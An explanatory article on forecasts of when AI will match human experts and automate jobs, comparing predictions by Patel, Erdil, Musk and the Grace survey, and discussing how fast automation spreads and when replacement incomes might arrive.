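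Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published in November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, meaning Erdil thinks it is equally likely to come before or after then.

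*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the best-known large survey of AI researchers, reports much later dates. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. They asked some when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every *occupation*, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

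Those two questions should have nearly the same answer, since an occupation is made of tasks. The 69-year gap suggests that the researchers had no settled view, or that they thought of obstacles in whole jobs that they overlooked in single tasks. The survey is also out of date, and the researchers would very likely give earlier dates today. The date for tasks moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, and they answered long before AI was writing most of Anthropic's code.

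| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI can replace the best AI researchers | 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Musk | Everyone has an "epic" income | 2031 to 2036 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (even odds) |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 (even odds) |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 (even odds) |

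Only Musk's date is a prediction about people's incomes. The AI Futures Project and Patel are mainly forecasting how good AI will be at thinking, and a company could have a brilliant AI researcher in 2027 and still employ human cleaners. Grace and colleagues also asked about physical work, but they told respondents to consider only whether machines could do it, not whether employers would use them. The early forecasts support Musk on how soon AI might do most desk work, but they provide little evidence about robots or incomes.

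Other business leaders have predicted shorter working weeks, which would still leave most people dependent on a job. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates expects a two-day week in less than ten years, according to Coacci, and Eric Yuan of the video-call company Zoom expects a three-day week. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, thinks a four-day week is likely but that people will be busier, because AI will let them pursue more of their ideas.

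Ioana Marinescu, whom Rogelberg interviewed about Musk's claim, agrees that full automation will come but doubts that it will take only 10 to 20 years. The price companies paid for a million AI tokens fell from $10 to $2.50 in the year to April 2025, but robots are still expensive and specialised. Marinescu argues that after two centuries of building machines, engineers have to work harder for each further improvement. This argument is more convincing for motors and gears than for the software that controls them, which has improved a lot in recent years. Marinescu's other reason, that employers are adopting AI more slowly than people expected, has held up well.

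The labour economist Samuel Solomon told Rogelberg that political support for people without jobs would be as important as the technology, and asked whether everyone would benefit. Anton Korinek said that if labour lost most of its economic value, "we'll have to rethink how our society is structured". Neither gave a date, and the timing of political change is at least as hard to predict as that of a new robot.

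### From a capable machine to an optional job

The first automatic telephone exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892, letting callers reach each other without an operator. Telephone companies kept using operators for decades, because the companies had to replace equipment town by town and operators were often cheaper or more convenient. The last hand-cranked exchange in the United States, in Bryant Pond, Maine, closed in 1983.

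Driving is at an early stage of the same process. Waymo's 270 million driverless miles and Tesla's 10 million together equal about what Americans drive in 45 minutes. The technology works in some places, but the companies still have to build cars, map cities, win permits and persuade passengers before many drivers lose their jobs.

Suppose employers hand over a fixed share *r* of the remaining human work each year. After *n* years, people still do

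(1 − *r*)ⁿ

of the original work. At 10% a year, machines need about 22 years to take over 90% of it, and at 25% a year they need eight. So if machines could do every job in 2030, they would be doing 90% of the work by 2052 at the slower pace or by 2038 at the faster one.

AI could spread faster than telephone exchanges did, because a company can install software in a day and AI agents can do much of the installing. New companies can also start without staff and take customers from old ones. But falling wages would slow the process. If a displaced office worker offers to do the job for half the pay, the employer saves less by using a machine. The remaining human work may also be the hardest to automate, in which case *r* would shrink over time.

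The income that would replace wages might not arrive when jobs disappear. Americans began losing jobs in the Depression in 1929. Congress created Social Security in 1935, and retired people received the first regular monthly payments in 1940. In 2020, by contrast, the Treasury sent out the first pandemic payments about two weeks after the law passed. A government can pay people quickly once politicians agree, so the delay depends mainly on how long they take to agree.

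Musk's company SpaceX plans to put one share into each American child's "Trump account", a government-backed investment account, and Musk has promised to add another in 2027. Perfil puts the value at about $18 billion for almost 70 million accounts, or roughly $260 a child. That is less than most adults earn in a week, and children generally can't withdraw the money until they turn 18.

An adequate income could also come before Erdil's full automation, since a rich country growing at its usual pace could afford one within a few decades. Work could then become optional sooner, but voters would have to pay for the income while most of them still had jobs.

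It would be more dangerous for jobs to disappear before abundance arrives. Lichtenberg reports that Vinod Khosla has predicted five years of rapid cost cutting followed by a decade of falling prices, a period that would last until about 2041 if it began now. Zanny Minton Beddoes suggested to Musk that people might revolt before they reached abundance, or elect a government that nationalised the companies. He conceded that the road would be bumpy.

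Someone who loses a job in 2032 and can't find another would need $160,000 to live on $40,000 a year until payments began in 2036. The $8,000 that a typical American family has in the bank would last about ten weeks.
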